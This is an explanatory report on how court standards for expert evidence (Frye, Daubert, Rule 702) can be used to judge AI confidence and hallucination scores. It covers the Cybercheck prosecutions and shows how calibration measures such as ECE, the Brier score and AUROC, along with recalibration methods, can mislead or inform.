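# Reliability standards for AI confidence scores in medical, legal and administrative decisions

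## What courts ask of scientific evidence and what an AI confidence score is

A confidence score is a number that an AI system attaches to an output to indicate how likely that output is to be correct. The output may be a diagnosis, a prediction or text from a language model. The main worry with language model text is hallucination, which is a statement that is false or unsupported by its sources but presented as sound. A hallucination score is meant to indicate how likely an output is to contain one. Both kinds of score matter most in consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect a person's health, liberty, legal position, income or access to public services.

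Suppose a caseworker in a disability benefits office is deciding a claim with 300 pages of medical records, which software has summarised. One line of the summary reads: "No treatment for heart failure since 2023 (92% confident)." If the line is right, the claim probably fails. Checking it means reading the file, which would take perhaps two hours, and other claims are waiting. She has to decide whether 92% is good enough to skip the reading, but the screen doesn't show how the number was produced. The developer may have compared a thousand such lines with the records and found 920 correct, or the language model may have written "92%" because someone had instructed it to end each line with a percentage.

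US judges have dealt with a version of her problem for a century. An expert states a conclusion with confidence, and the jurors who must use it lack the knowledge to check it. The criteria judges developed to screen such testimony govern evidence in court. A benefits office or a hospital has no duty to apply them, but they are a useful place to start because they address what support a technical claim should have before a layperson relies on it.

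### How US courts came to screen experts

The history begins with *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about a lie detector. James Alphonso Frye, on trial for murder, wanted an expert to tell the court the result of a "deception test", which rested on the idea that a person's emotions show in his blood pressure. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the D.C. Circuit agreed on appeal because the test had not won "general acceptance" among scientists. Federal and state courts widely adopted that standard. It is still the law in some US jurisdictions, according to *Frye's Backstory* (2014), though a standard based on Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has largely replaced it. Frye's blood-pressure reading was supposed to show whether somebody's statement was true, and a hallucination score has much the same purpose.

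The advantage of *Frye* was that a judge did not need to understand the science. He could "count heads" in the relevant field, as the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual on science for federal judges, puts it. But a sound new method stayed out of court until the field accepted it.

When the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, Rule 702 allowed a qualified expert to testify if specialised knowledge would "assist" the jury. The rule did not mention *Frye*, and lawyers argued for years over whether the old test had survived. The Supreme Court settled the point in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug taken during pregnancy, had caused birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of earlier population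 studies, and the trial judge excluded this evidence because it lacked general acceptance. The justices held that general acceptance could not be the only test. They made trial judges "gatekeepers" who must find scientific testimony both relevant and reliable before a jury hears it. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would require judges to become "amateur scientists".

The change did not help the plaintiffs. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court excluded their experts again. The experts had done their research for the lawsuit, had not had it peer reviewed, and had not explained their method. The judges wrote that they had only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability" to go on. An AI confidence score backed only by its developer's assurances has the same weakness.

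### What the five factors were meant to detect

*Daubert* gave judges five considerations, now called the Daubert factors. The first is whether the technique has been or could be tested, which helps catch claims that no result could contradict, what the federal rules committee later called a "subjective, conclusory approach that cannot reasonably be assessed for reliability". Peer review and publication expose the work to people who may find faults its authors missed. The known or potential error rate measures how often the technique goes wrong in use, which judges cannot learn from a plausible theory alone. Standards and controls guard against results that depend on who runs the technique and how. General acceptance, kept from *Frye*, guards against methods that only their inventors accept.

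In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the Sixth Circuit applied the factors to a number produced by forensic software. Prosecutors wanted to link a defendant to a gun whose handle carried DNA from several people. A program called STRmix had produced a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1 in favour of his being one of them. The trial judge thought the method unreliable and excluded the evidence, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling. The National Academies set out the court's reasons factor by factor. Laboratories had tested the program on DNA mixtures they had made themselves, so they knew the right answers. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed it, and people not involved in its development had carried out two of three studies on it. It correctly excluded non-contributors 99.1% of the time, and gave extremely low ratios to those it failed to exclude. A national association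 of forensic laboratories had written standards for such software, and the FBI used it.

None of that evidence came from the ratio of 49 million, because the size of a ratio doesn't show whether it is reliable. The court had to look at trials with known answers, where the program's errors could be detected. In those trials, the program failed to exclude about 9 in 1,000 non-contributors. That error rate was a separate and far less dramatic figure than the ratio the jury would hear.

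Two later U.S. Supreme Court cases settled questions that *Daubert* had left open. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, toxic chemicals in the transformer fluid he had worked with. His experts relied on infant mice that had developed a different cancer after massive injected doses, and on four studies of human populations. One of the four never mentioned PCBs, and another followed people exposed to many other possible carcinogens. The majority upheld the exclusion of this testimony, finding "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered" and holding that an expert's word alone could not close it. Justice Stevens dissented on this part because the experts had relied on all the studies together, while the majority had rejected them one at a time. The justices also held that appeals courts should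 overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert evidence only for abuse of discretion.

The other case concerned a tyre that blew out and a minivan that overturned, killing a passenger. Dennis Carlson, a tyre-failure analyst, looked for four physical signs of abuse by the owner, and if he found fewer than two, he generally concluded that the tyre was defective. He made fine judgements about uneven wear, yet he could not say whether the tyre had run 10,000 miles or 50,000. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Co., Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the gatekeeping duty to every kind of expert, including engineers. It also required judges to assess whether a method is reliable for the specific conclusion drawn from it. Here, that meant asking whether Carlson's version of the method could establish why this particular tyre had failed, since nobody disputed that experts can often detect tyre abuse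 by sight and touch. A similar problem arises when software reports 92% confidence but its method may support no more than "probably".

*Kumho Tire* also gives the fullest explanation of how flexible the five factors are. A judge may use any of them, or none, depending on the evidence. A lack of peer review may mean only that the particular application never interested a scientist before. General acceptance proves little if the whole discipline is unsound, and the justices gave astrology as an example. A pass-or-fail checklist for AI scores would therefore apply the factors more rigidly than the Court did. Justice Scalia cautioned, however, that although the factors are not "holy writ", ignoring one of them may be unreasonable in a given case.

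### What Rule 702 now requires

The rules committee wrote these decisions into Rule 702 in 2000. Testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, it must come from reliable principles and methods, and the expert must have applied those methods reliably to the case. Many judges still treated weak foundations as a question for the jury. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), Daniel Capra, the committee's long-serving reporter, described the six years of work that went into correcting this practice.

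Under the amended *Rule 702* in the U.S. Code (2023), the party offering the expert (the proponent) must show the court that the testimony "more likely than not" meets each requirement. The amendment also addresses experts who use a sound method but claim more than it can support. In one federal case, for example, a witness gave the precise location of a mobile phone although the technique could place it only within a general area. In its note, the committee tells forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty where the method is subjective, and says the judge should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate.

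The "more likely than not" standard requires a probability of just over 50%, but it applies to the reliability of the method, while an AI confidence score applies to the conclusion. A score of 92% therefore does not meet the standard by itself. The party offering it must still show that the procedure that produced it is probably reliable. This bar is not especially high, since the party need not prove the expert correct, and the committee observed in 2000 that judges admit most expert testimony.

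Judges can allow some leniency because a trial has other safeguards. In *Daubert* the justices named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as the usual answers to "shaky but admissible" testimony. The caseworker has no opposing lawyer to question the 92%, and the claimant may never learn that it existed, which is a reason to require more evidence when screening scores outside court than inside it. Judicial discretion is also a poor model for screening software. Two judges can lawfully reach opposite conclusions about similar experts, which is tolerable when each ruling decides one case, but the same software may process thousands of claims. Even in court, Rule 702 was written for human witnesses, and a proposed Rule 707 is meant for machine output offered without one.

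### The kinds of score

Numbers that look alike on a screen can have very different origins. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, surveyed most of the methods that people use for language models. With the older scores from image classification and forensic science added, the main kinds are these:

- Classifier probability: a system that picks from a fixed list of labels, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", divides 100% among them and reports the share of the winner.
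- Token probability: a language model writes in small units called tokens, each a word or part of one, and the score reflects how probable the model made the tokens it wrote.
- Confidence stated in words: the model includes a phrase or figure in its answer, such as "fairly sure" or "90%".
- Agreement among repeated answers: the system answers the same question many times, and the score rises with the share of answers that match.
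- A separate detector's score: a second program examines the output, or the first model's internal activity, and estimates whether the output is sound.
- Likelihood ratio: the forensic score in *Gissantaner*, which states how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

The caseworker's 92% could be any of the first five. The likelihood ratio is the exception because it is not a percentage and does not give the probability that the hypothesis is true.

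The uncertainty behind a score can also have more than one source. Kang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in the data (aleatoric) from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic). In the benefits office, the medical file might contradict itself, with one doctor recording treatment and another denying it. Or the file might be clear and the software poor at reading cardiology notes. The caseworker should write to the claimant's doctors in the first case and read the file herself in the second, but she cannot tell from a single percentage which case she has.

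### Judging the score apart from the answer

Each of these scores is a claim about another claim, and it can be wrong separately. For example, "92% confident" may describe the statement "No treatment since 2023", which is itself a claim about a patient. A test showing that the software usually summarises files correctly is therefore no evidence that its percentages are reliable. Kang and colleagues point out that models with high accuracy can still give confident wrong answers in unfamiliar conditions. A mediocre system, on the other hand, can have a very useful score if the score is low whenever the system is wrong.

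A confidence score can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy, so in a well-calibrated score, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones.

Suppose the benefits office tests two systems on 100 files each, and staff then read every file to see which summaries were right. System A gets 90 summaries right and marks all 100 "90% confident". It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the wrong summaries have the same score as the right ones and the caseworker can't tell which to check. System B gets only 60 right, and marks those "99% confident" and the 40 wrong ones "95% confident". It is badly calibrated, because its average stated confidence is above 97% and its accuracy is 60%, but it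 ranks every correct summary above every incorrect one. A caseworker who knew this could catch all 40 errors by checking the summaries marked 95%, but one who took the scores at face value would probably check nothing and miss them all.

System A is more accurate than System B, but its score is useless for deciding which files to open. System B's score could be valuable, but only to someone who has seen the results of the trial. In both cases, the knowledge that matters comes from the staff who read the files and can't be obtained from the percentage alone.

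The caseworker cannot run that trial between claims, nor can a doctor between patients. Rehnquist doubted that even federal judges, with lawyers and experts on both sides, were equipped to assess scientific methods. If the work is done at all, the provider that supplies the system or the deployer that uses it will mostly have to do it beforehand. Regulators need to decide how much evidence to demand from each that a score means what it appears to mean, and how much of that evidence users and affected people should see, before the score may inform a decision about a patient, a litigant or a benefit claimant.

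## Stating what a score claims so that it can be tested

The first Daubert factor is whether a claim can be tested, which requires a possible result that would count against it. "92% confident" by itself has no such result. If the caseworker finds in the file that the claimant had treatment in 2024, the developer can reply that this was one of the 8 wrong lines in every 100 that the score allowed for. No single case can contradict a percentage between 0 and 100, so the claim has to be about a group of cases, and somebody has to define that group.

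### What the percentage leaves open

"No treatment for heart failure since 2023" could mean that the file records no treatment, or that the claimant received none. The two differ if a hospital never sent its records. It is also unclear whether a repeat prescription for water tablets counts as treatment, since doctors prescribe them for high blood pressure as well as heart failure. Two careful testers who settled these points differently could report different accuracy for the same software.

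The unit a score applies to matters just as much. If the 92% applies to each line of a 20-line summary and errors occur independently, the chance that the whole summary is correct is 0.92^20, or about 19%. In practice errors probably cluster in difficult files, which would leave more summaries free of errors, but a caseworker who applies the 92% to the whole summary could still be badly wrong.

The claim also depends on who checks the lines and what they check them against. A doctor, a caseworker and a second language model may mark the same line differently. A result holds only for the kind of file, the version of the software and the period that the test covered. A developer who tested typed hospital letters has learned little about handwritten notes. If the provider has since replaced the underlying model, the old result may no longer apply.

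### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination scores have a further problem, because people use "hallucination" for different faults. A statement can be false, lack support in the document that the system was supposed to use, or cite a source that does not exist, such as an invented court case. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of benchmarks (standard test sets) for hallucination detectors, points out that the first two faults can occur separately. A true statement may have no support in the document, and the document may support a false one.

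Suppose the benefits software writes a ten-sentence summary. Five sentences are true and the file supports them. Two state general medical facts that are true but not in the file, for example that beta blockers are a common treatment for heart failure. One repeats a hospital's mistake about the year of an operation, so it is false although the file supports it. Another states that the claimant has had no treatment since 2023, but the file records treatment in 2024. The last reads "A cardiologist's report of March 2024 found that she can walk a mile", but there is no such report and she cannot walk that far.

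Some evaluators count sentences, some count whole answers, and others split the text into separate factual claims. Suppose the ten sentences contain 25 claims. Each faulty sentence has one bad claim, except the last, which has two bad claims, that the report exists and that she can walk a mile.

| What counts as a hallucination | Share of 10 sentences | Share of 25 claims | Share of answers with at least one |
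| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False in the world | 30% (3) | 16% (4) | 100% (1 of 1) |
| Unsupported by the file | 40% (4) | 20% (5) | 100% (1 of 1) |
| Cites a source that does not exist | 10% (1) | 4% (1) | 100% (1 of 1) |

The same summary can therefore have a hallucination rate anywhere from 4% to 100%. A developer could lower the claim-based figures further by splitting the sound sentences into more claims. With 40 claims instead of 25, the four false ones would make up 10% of the total instead of 16%. The caseworker would still read the same summary, but the developer could advertise a different rate. Texas has already settled with a company over advertised hallucination rates.

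None of the three definitions quite fits the caseworker's purposes. The missing treatment and the claim that she can walk a mile are the two errors that could lose the claimant her benefit. A test for unsupported statements catches both, but it also counts two harmless medical facts and misses the wrong year. I would still start with that test for summaries, because the caseworker can apply it using only the file, and I would separately report errors that could change the decision.

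Belikova and Rykov write a detector's result as S(d; B), where d is the detector and B is the benchmark. B consists of the cases, the way the errors arose, the unit, the available labels, the rule for applying those labels and the metric. Changing any of these can change the result even if the detector stays the same. They conclude that headline scores from benchmarks that differ in these ways are not directly comparable, even when researchers report them as measures of the same thing.

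To illustrate this, they scored one prediction of where an error lay in a text against test sets that marked errors by character, word, entity or sentence. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

People also disagree about the boundaries of an error. About eleven annotators marked the hallucinated passages in each of 154 English answers from the Mu-SHROOM benchmark. Belikova and Rykov scored each annotator as if they were a detector, using the majority view of the others as the reference. The average score was 0.29 when the metric required identical boundaries and 0.65 when it measured overlapping characters. A detector that scores 0.65 on such a test might be poor, or it might be about as good as a person.

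The origin of a benchmark's errors also matters. Some benchmarks collect mistakes that models made in normal use. PsiloQA provokes mistakes by withholding the text needed to answer the question, and other benchmarks contain errors that researchers created deliberately. A detector that finds planted errors will not necessarily find natural ones, so a benefits office should ask which kind was used to calculate a published figure.

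### Cybercheck

These ambiguities can at least be cleared up if someone knows how the number was produced. Nobody outside Global Intelligence, the Canadian company that sold Cybercheck to US police, could find out how the software produced its numbers. WIRED's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) reconstructed Cybercheck's history from court filings, testimony and police records. The software searches public web data and assembles a suspect's "cyber profile" from email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. It then reports which wireless devices the profile came into contact with, and therefore where the suspect supposedly was. Each report gives an accuracy percentage. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, has testified that the process is fully automated.

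On 2 August 2020, gunmen in Akron, Ohio, killed a 20-month-old boy, Tyree Halsell. Detectives suspected Phillip Mendoza, but warrants for phone location data from Sprint and Google produced nothing that placed him at the scene. Two years later, a Cybercheck report put his profile there with "93.13 percent" accuracy. His lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the report had the wrong date, apparently because someone in the police department had typed 20 August instead of 2 August. Cybercheck then produced a second report with the right date. Everything else was identical, including the devices, the time of day and the 93.13% figure.

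The company stood by both reports and told WIRED that it was "not uncommon" to find the same profile and device at one location on different dates. That is possible, but on that explanation, what looked like a failed test no longer counts as one. Both reports gave a score of 93.13%. If that is the chance that Mendoza was there at the time, it is hard to see why the scores for the two dates would match to two decimal places. If it is the chance that the email addresses belonged to him, it is weak evidence of where he was on either date.

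The two decimal places in 93.13% are odd, because establishing that accuracy to within a hundredth of a percentage point would take roughly 25 million test cases with known answers. Mosher testified in November 2022 that Cybercheck had run about 2,900 location searches since January 2021, which would give a margin of error of nearly one percentage point either way. He also said that the software had given the wrong location in only one of those searches. A May 2024 NBC News report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes another Akron case in which Mosher put the accuracy at 98.2%, and a defence filing gave no details of how the figure was calculated. Even if all 2,900 searches had been rated at 98.2%, about 52 should have been wrong, so a single error doesn't fit the ratings.

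Sheriff's deputies in Texas were investigating the murder of a woman whose burned body was found in a roadside field. Cybercheck reported, with a claimed accuracy of 97.25%, that the profile of her former boyfriend, Sergio Cerna, had contacted a wireless printer near the scene. The defence requested a Daubert hearing, held in January 2024. Halfway through the hearing, before the defence could cross-examine Mosher, the prosecutor decided not to use the report. She told WIRED that she would have needed to authenticate the data, and by then nobody could find the printer. A jury convicted Cerna without the Cybercheck report.

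Investigators could not go back to the data because Cybercheck had not kept it. According to Mosher's testimony, the software does not record where it gets its data, how it connects items or how it calculates a particular accuracy figure. It uses contradictory information, such as signs that an email address belongs to someone else, to calculate the accuracy figure, then discards that information. Mosher said that keeping everything would take "zettabytes" of storage, and that a skilled investigator with the report would reach exactly the same results.

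People can test that last statement, and the results were poor. Defence experts in the 98.2% case could not find the social media accounts listed in the report. Researchers at the SANS Institute, which provides cybersecurity training, told WIRED that learning when a device contacted a network requires intercepting the signal or seeing private logs, neither of which is public data. The company replied that outside analysts do replicate its findings by hand, but did not address the point about logs.

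Police had mixed results with Cybercheck. An email provider told Ohio investigators that an address in one report had never existed. In another case, Cybercheck placed an abducted girl and her mother in Oregon, and police later learned that they had lived there. The detective had been unable to use the lead to get a search warrant because it came with no supporting evidence. A lawyer for the Akron prosecutors said that in the cases that went to trial, some of Cybercheck's findings matched what detectives had found on their own. This is some evidence in its favour, but prosecutors are more likely to take a case to trial when the evidence agrees.

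### How the courts dealt with it

Prosecutors dropped the Cybercheck evidence in Mendoza's case two days before a Daubert hearing, and later withdrew it in three more cases. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and was sentenced to at least 15 years, so neither his case nor Cerna's led to a ruling on whether the percentages were meaningful. A New York judge did exclude Cybercheck evidence in 2023 after finding that prosecutors had not shown it to be reliable or well accepted, according to the NBC report in the AI Incident Database.

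In Ohio, Javion Rankin's lawyers asked for the software and for the data behind the "accuracy and strength values" in the report on him. When prosecutors did not supply the software's algorithms, the trial judge excluded the report. The Ninth District Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *State of Ohio, Appellant v. Javion D. Rankin, Appellee* (2024), published by FindLaw. The trial judge had relied on evidence outside the record by trying to replicate the findings with Google, and had not properly applied the rule on disclosure.

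A week earlier, in *State v. Carr*, the same court had reversed a similar exclusion. Judge Sutton (2024) held that the trial court should have considered milder measures first, such as a postponement, a subpoena to Mosher or a Daubert hearing, which the defence had never requested. Mosher had testified that in another case he offered to spend days showing defence experts how the algorithms worked. Both appeal rulings concerned how the trial judges had handled disclosure, and neither found Cybercheck reliable.

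Juries heard the evidence when defence lawyers did not object. Adarus Black's lawyers challenged Mosher's testimony only after Black was convicted of murder, so on appeal he had to show that it had affected the verdict. In *State v. Black*, Judge Flagg Lanzinger (2024) assumed without deciding that the testimony was improper. She upheld the conviction because of the other evidence, including video of the car and Black's 19 months on the run. She had also affirmed the conviction in *State v. Mahdi* (2023), where the defence also did not challenge the tool at trial.

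A finding can also have consequences without reaching a jury. New York State Police cited Cybercheck in the 2023 complaint against Edward Holley over a murder 20 years earlier, as Gomez reported in *News 12 uncovers 'questionable' AI evidence used by state police* (2024). The special prosecutor said she had "not relied" on it. After a first trial ended without a verdict, a jury acquitted Holley in March 2026, according to *New York v Edward Holley*, a case page from Cybergenetics, whose DNA software featured in the trial. The acquittal is weak evidence about Cybercheck, but police had already used it to support an arrest.

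### The minimum wording and records

A provider can avoid most of these problems by completing one sentence before anyone uses the score:

> *System and version* gave some *units* from *population and period* a score in *range*. When *reviewers* use *evidence* to check those *units*, they will find that between *low*% and *high*% meet *definition of correct*.

For the benefits software, the statement might read, "This statement covers disability claims that reached this office between January and June 2026. When two caseworkers use the whole file to check the summary lines that version 4.1 marked 90–94% confident, they will find that the file supports between 89% and 95% of those lines." The caseworkers should not see the score while they check, and the provider should say in advance who decides if the caseworkers disagree.

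A test can show this statement to be false. Suppose the office randomly selects 500 such lines, each from a different file. If the true share is 92%, the number of correct lines will fall between 448 and 472 about 19 times in 20. A result of 400 would show that the claim was wrong, and the provider could not attribute the 100 errors to the expected 8%. The provider must set the range before the test, since a range set afterwards can be made to fit any result.

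The office must keep enough records for someone else to repeat the check. For each score, it needs the output, the number, the date, the software version and settings, and the material that affected the result, including anything that pointed the other way. If the score came from agreement among repeated answers, the office needs those answers too, because the model may give different ones next time. These records are much smaller than the zettabytes Mosher described. The office doesn't need to copy everything the software searched, and if the material is already in the claimant's file, a page reference is enough and avoids making another copy of her medical history.

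The office should keep these records for at least as long as the claimant can challenge the decision. It should secure access to them in the purchase contract, so that it does not have to argue about access when a claimant appeals. In *Carr*, Sutton left open whether a private vendor's data and algorithms count as "reasonably available" to the state that relies on them.

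## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The sample statement for the benefits software covered only lines marked 90–94% confident, so testing it shows only whether that band is accurate. To judge the whole score, a tester must compare stated confidence with accuracy at every level and then summarise the differences. Most methods for this come from weather forecasting, where anyone can check whether it rains on 70% of the days with a "70% chance of rain".

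### Four measures of the same test

Suppose staff check 1,000 of the software's answers against the files, and the software has used only three scores.

| Score | Answers | Right | Accuracy | 95% range for true accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 400 | 340 | 85% | 81–88% |
| 0.75 | 400 | 280 | 70% | 65–74% |
| 0.55 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 43–57% |

The last column accounts for chance in which answers the staff checked. The top score is clearly too high and the middle one probably is, but the bottom one could be correct.

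A reliability diagram is a graph of this table, with the score on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated score produces points along the diagonal. Here all three points are below it, which means the software is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers. The tester sorts the N answers into bins of similar scores. If a bin holds n answers with an average score of c, and a share a of them are right, then:

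> ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.07, so the software's confidence is wrong by 7 percentage points on average. An average can hide a serious fault in a small bin. If ten answers in 1,000 had a score of 0.99 and only five were right, they would add 0.005 to the ECE, even though these are the answers a caseworker is least likely to check.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

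> Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

An answer scored 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, so confident errors are expensive. Lower is better, and the 1,000 answers average 0.1905. That figure means little alone, but the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into three parts. With m as the overall share of right answers, here 0.72, and with each bin holding a single score:

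> Brier score = Σ (n/N)(c − a)² − Σ (n/N)(a − m)² + m(1 − m)

The first part, reliability, measures the same gaps as ECE but squares them. Despite the name, a high value is bad, and the term is unrelated to reliability under Rule 702. The second, resolution, measures how far accuracy in each bin differs from overall accuracy. A high value is good because it means the confidence score separates better answers from worse ones. The third, uncertainty, depends only on how often the system is right. The example gives 0.0055 − 0.0166 + 0.2016 = 0.1905.

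The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than random scoring. The 720 right and 280 wrong answers form 201,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 102,800 of them and ties in 64,000, so the AUROC is 134,800/201,600, or 0.67.

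### A perfect ECE from a useless score

Suppose the developer replaces all three scores with 0.72. Stated confidence then matches accuracy exactly, so ECE falls from 0.07 to zero. Resolution also falls to zero, the AUROC drops to 0.50, and the Brier score rises to 0.2016. The score no longer helps separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, which was also the fault of System A in the first section, which marked every summary 90%. A developer who reported only ECE could still advertise perfect calibration.

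Real scores show a milder version of this problem. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three scores on the same 842 questions, where overall accuracy was 28%. Confidence that the models stated in words had the lowest ECE, at 0.033 with ten bins, and agreement among repeated answers had the highest, at 0.068. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence, after adjustment, did well on ECE because it stayed close to the overall accuracy, never going above 0.50 in nine of the ten test settings. A buyer who chose by ECE would have picked the score that was worst at finding errors.

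AUROC has the opposite weakness. It uses only the order of the scores, so System B, which marked right answers 99% and wrong ones 95%, has a perfect AUROC of 1. The Brier score reflects both faults but also depends on how easy the test was. On a set where the system is right 95% of the time, a constant confidence of 95% would give a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than the 0.1905 above, but wouldn't help the user tell which answers are right.

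Resolution is also hard to compare between systems, because it can never exceed the uncertainty term. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a medical image model to give a probability for each possible finding, and compared it with a version that wrote its answers as text. The two versions identified chest X-ray findings about equally well, but the probability version had a lower ECE (0.01, against 0.30) and a lower resolution (0.010, against 0.078). When the testers ranked answers by confidence and dropped the least confident ones step by step, the average error rate was about 1% for the probability version and 25% for the text version. Resolution may therefore have fallen partly because there were fewer errors to separate from correct answers. No single figure would have shown all this. The text version's probabilities also had to be reconstructed, which may have made it look worse.

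### How bins and sample size change the result

The worked example had only three scores, so each could have its own bin. When scores take many values, the tester has to choose the bins, and a bad choice can hide gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose 100 answers have a score of 0.91 and 99 are right, while another 100 have a score of 0.99 and 91 are right. The answers with the higher score are wrong more often. But with ten equal bins, all 200 answers fall between 0.9 and 1, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is zero. With twenty equal bins, the two sets fall into separate bins and ECE is 0.08.

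Language models are especially sensitive to the choice of bins because they often state round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on one test changed by up to about 13% of its value between ten and twenty bins, as clusters of answers at 90, 95 and 100 moved across bin boundaries. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) found that switching from bins of equal width to bins holding equal numbers of answers raised the ECE of Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.075 to 0.156. The switch barely affected Jev, a model built to return probabilities, whose ECE went from 0.157 to 0.154. Sonnet 5's error therefore went from about half of Jev's to slightly above it.

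The choice of binning rule does not always matter so much. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) applied five binning rules to one model's scores before and after two kinds of adjustment. The ECE of the unadjusted scores ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 depending on the rule, but the three versions ranked in the same order under all five. A large difference in ECE can hold across binning rules, and a tester can check this by trying several.

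Small samples create a different problem, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy, and ECE counts every gap as an error. If the three scores in the worked example were perfectly calibrated, a test of 1,000 answers would still give an ECE of about 0.016 on average. With 100 answers it would be about 0.05, not far below the 0.07 that the overconfident software received. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated image classifier, each with 200 cases and the customary 15 equal-width bins. The classifier repeatedly appeared to have large calibration errors. The paper also reports that this bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models and that using bins with equal numbers of cases reduced it.

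The bias can lead developers to choose the wrong method for adjusting confidence scores. Roelofs and colleagues used each measure to choose the best method for ten image models, then checked whether a more careful estimate led to the same choice. The choices matched for three models when they used the usual ECE and for seven when they used their own version.

Expected calibration error (ECE) also varies from sample to sample. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated samples from a 771-item test of gender bias in language models. ECE averaged 0.263 with 50 items (standard deviation 0.038) and 0.240 with 500 items (standard deviation 0.008). However, the 500-item samples share most of their items, so their results vary less than those from independent samples would.

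According to Futami and Fujisawa's *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the bias from binning may shrink only with the cube root of the number of test cases, even with the best number of bins, so halving it could take eight times as many cases. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, explain that no method can guarantee an accurate ECE without assumptions about the data, because accuracy could jump up and down between neighbouring scores in ways that a finite test would miss.

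Their alternative sorts the answers by score instead of grouping them into bins. It subtracts each score from its outcome (1 or 0) and multiplies each difference by the next one. If the scores are calibrated, these products average about zero. If the scores are too high across some range, neighbouring differences tend to be negative together, so their products tend to be positive. On average, the resulting estimate never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it comes close when accuracy changes smoothly with the score. Its main value to a regulator is as a check that doesn't depend on the developer's choice of bins.

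### What recalibration can and cannot repair

If a developer knows that answers given a confidence score of 95% are correct only 85% of the time, the obvious remedy is to report 85% instead. Recalibration makes this correction using a set of checked answers, and two methods are common.

Temperature scaling adjusts every score with one number, T. For a single percentage p, it calculates the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by T and converts back:

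> new score = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

A T above 1 moves scores towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. The developer chooses the T that makes the observed results most probable, which is about 1.6 for the 1,000 answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues introduced the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), after finding that neural networks had become less well calibrated even as they made fewer errors. They reported that the method was often the most effective repair, although it was also the simplest.

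Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score, but merges neighboring scores if accuracy falls as the score rises. If 240 of the 400 answers at 0.75 had been right (60%) and 130 of the 200 at 0.55 (65%), all 600 would receive the pooled value of 62%. The actual example needs no merging, and the new scores are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50.

| Version | Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
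| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.070 | 0.1905 | 0.67 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 1.6 | 0.86, 0.67, 0.53 | 0.025 | 0.1857 | 0.67 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 | 0 | 0.1850 | 0.67 |
| Same score for all | 0.72 | 0 | 0.2016 | 0.50 |

The zero for isotonic regression is too optimistic because the same answers were used to fit the new scores and to test them. Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that estimates from a single sample exaggerate what recalibration can achieve. On separate data, isotonic regression can do worse than a simpler method. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, which fitted and tested on different items, temperature scaling reduced ECE with ten bins from 0.143 to 0.073, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.108. Isotonic regression estimates more values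 from the same number of answers, so it is more likely to fit chance patterns in them.

The AUROC column is the same for the first three rows because neither method added any information about which answers were right. The forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert state that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. System A would therefore gain nothing from either method. System B could gain a great deal from isotonic regression, which would change its 99% scores to 100% and its 95% scores to 0%. Temperature scaling could not do that, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never moves a score from above 50% to below it.

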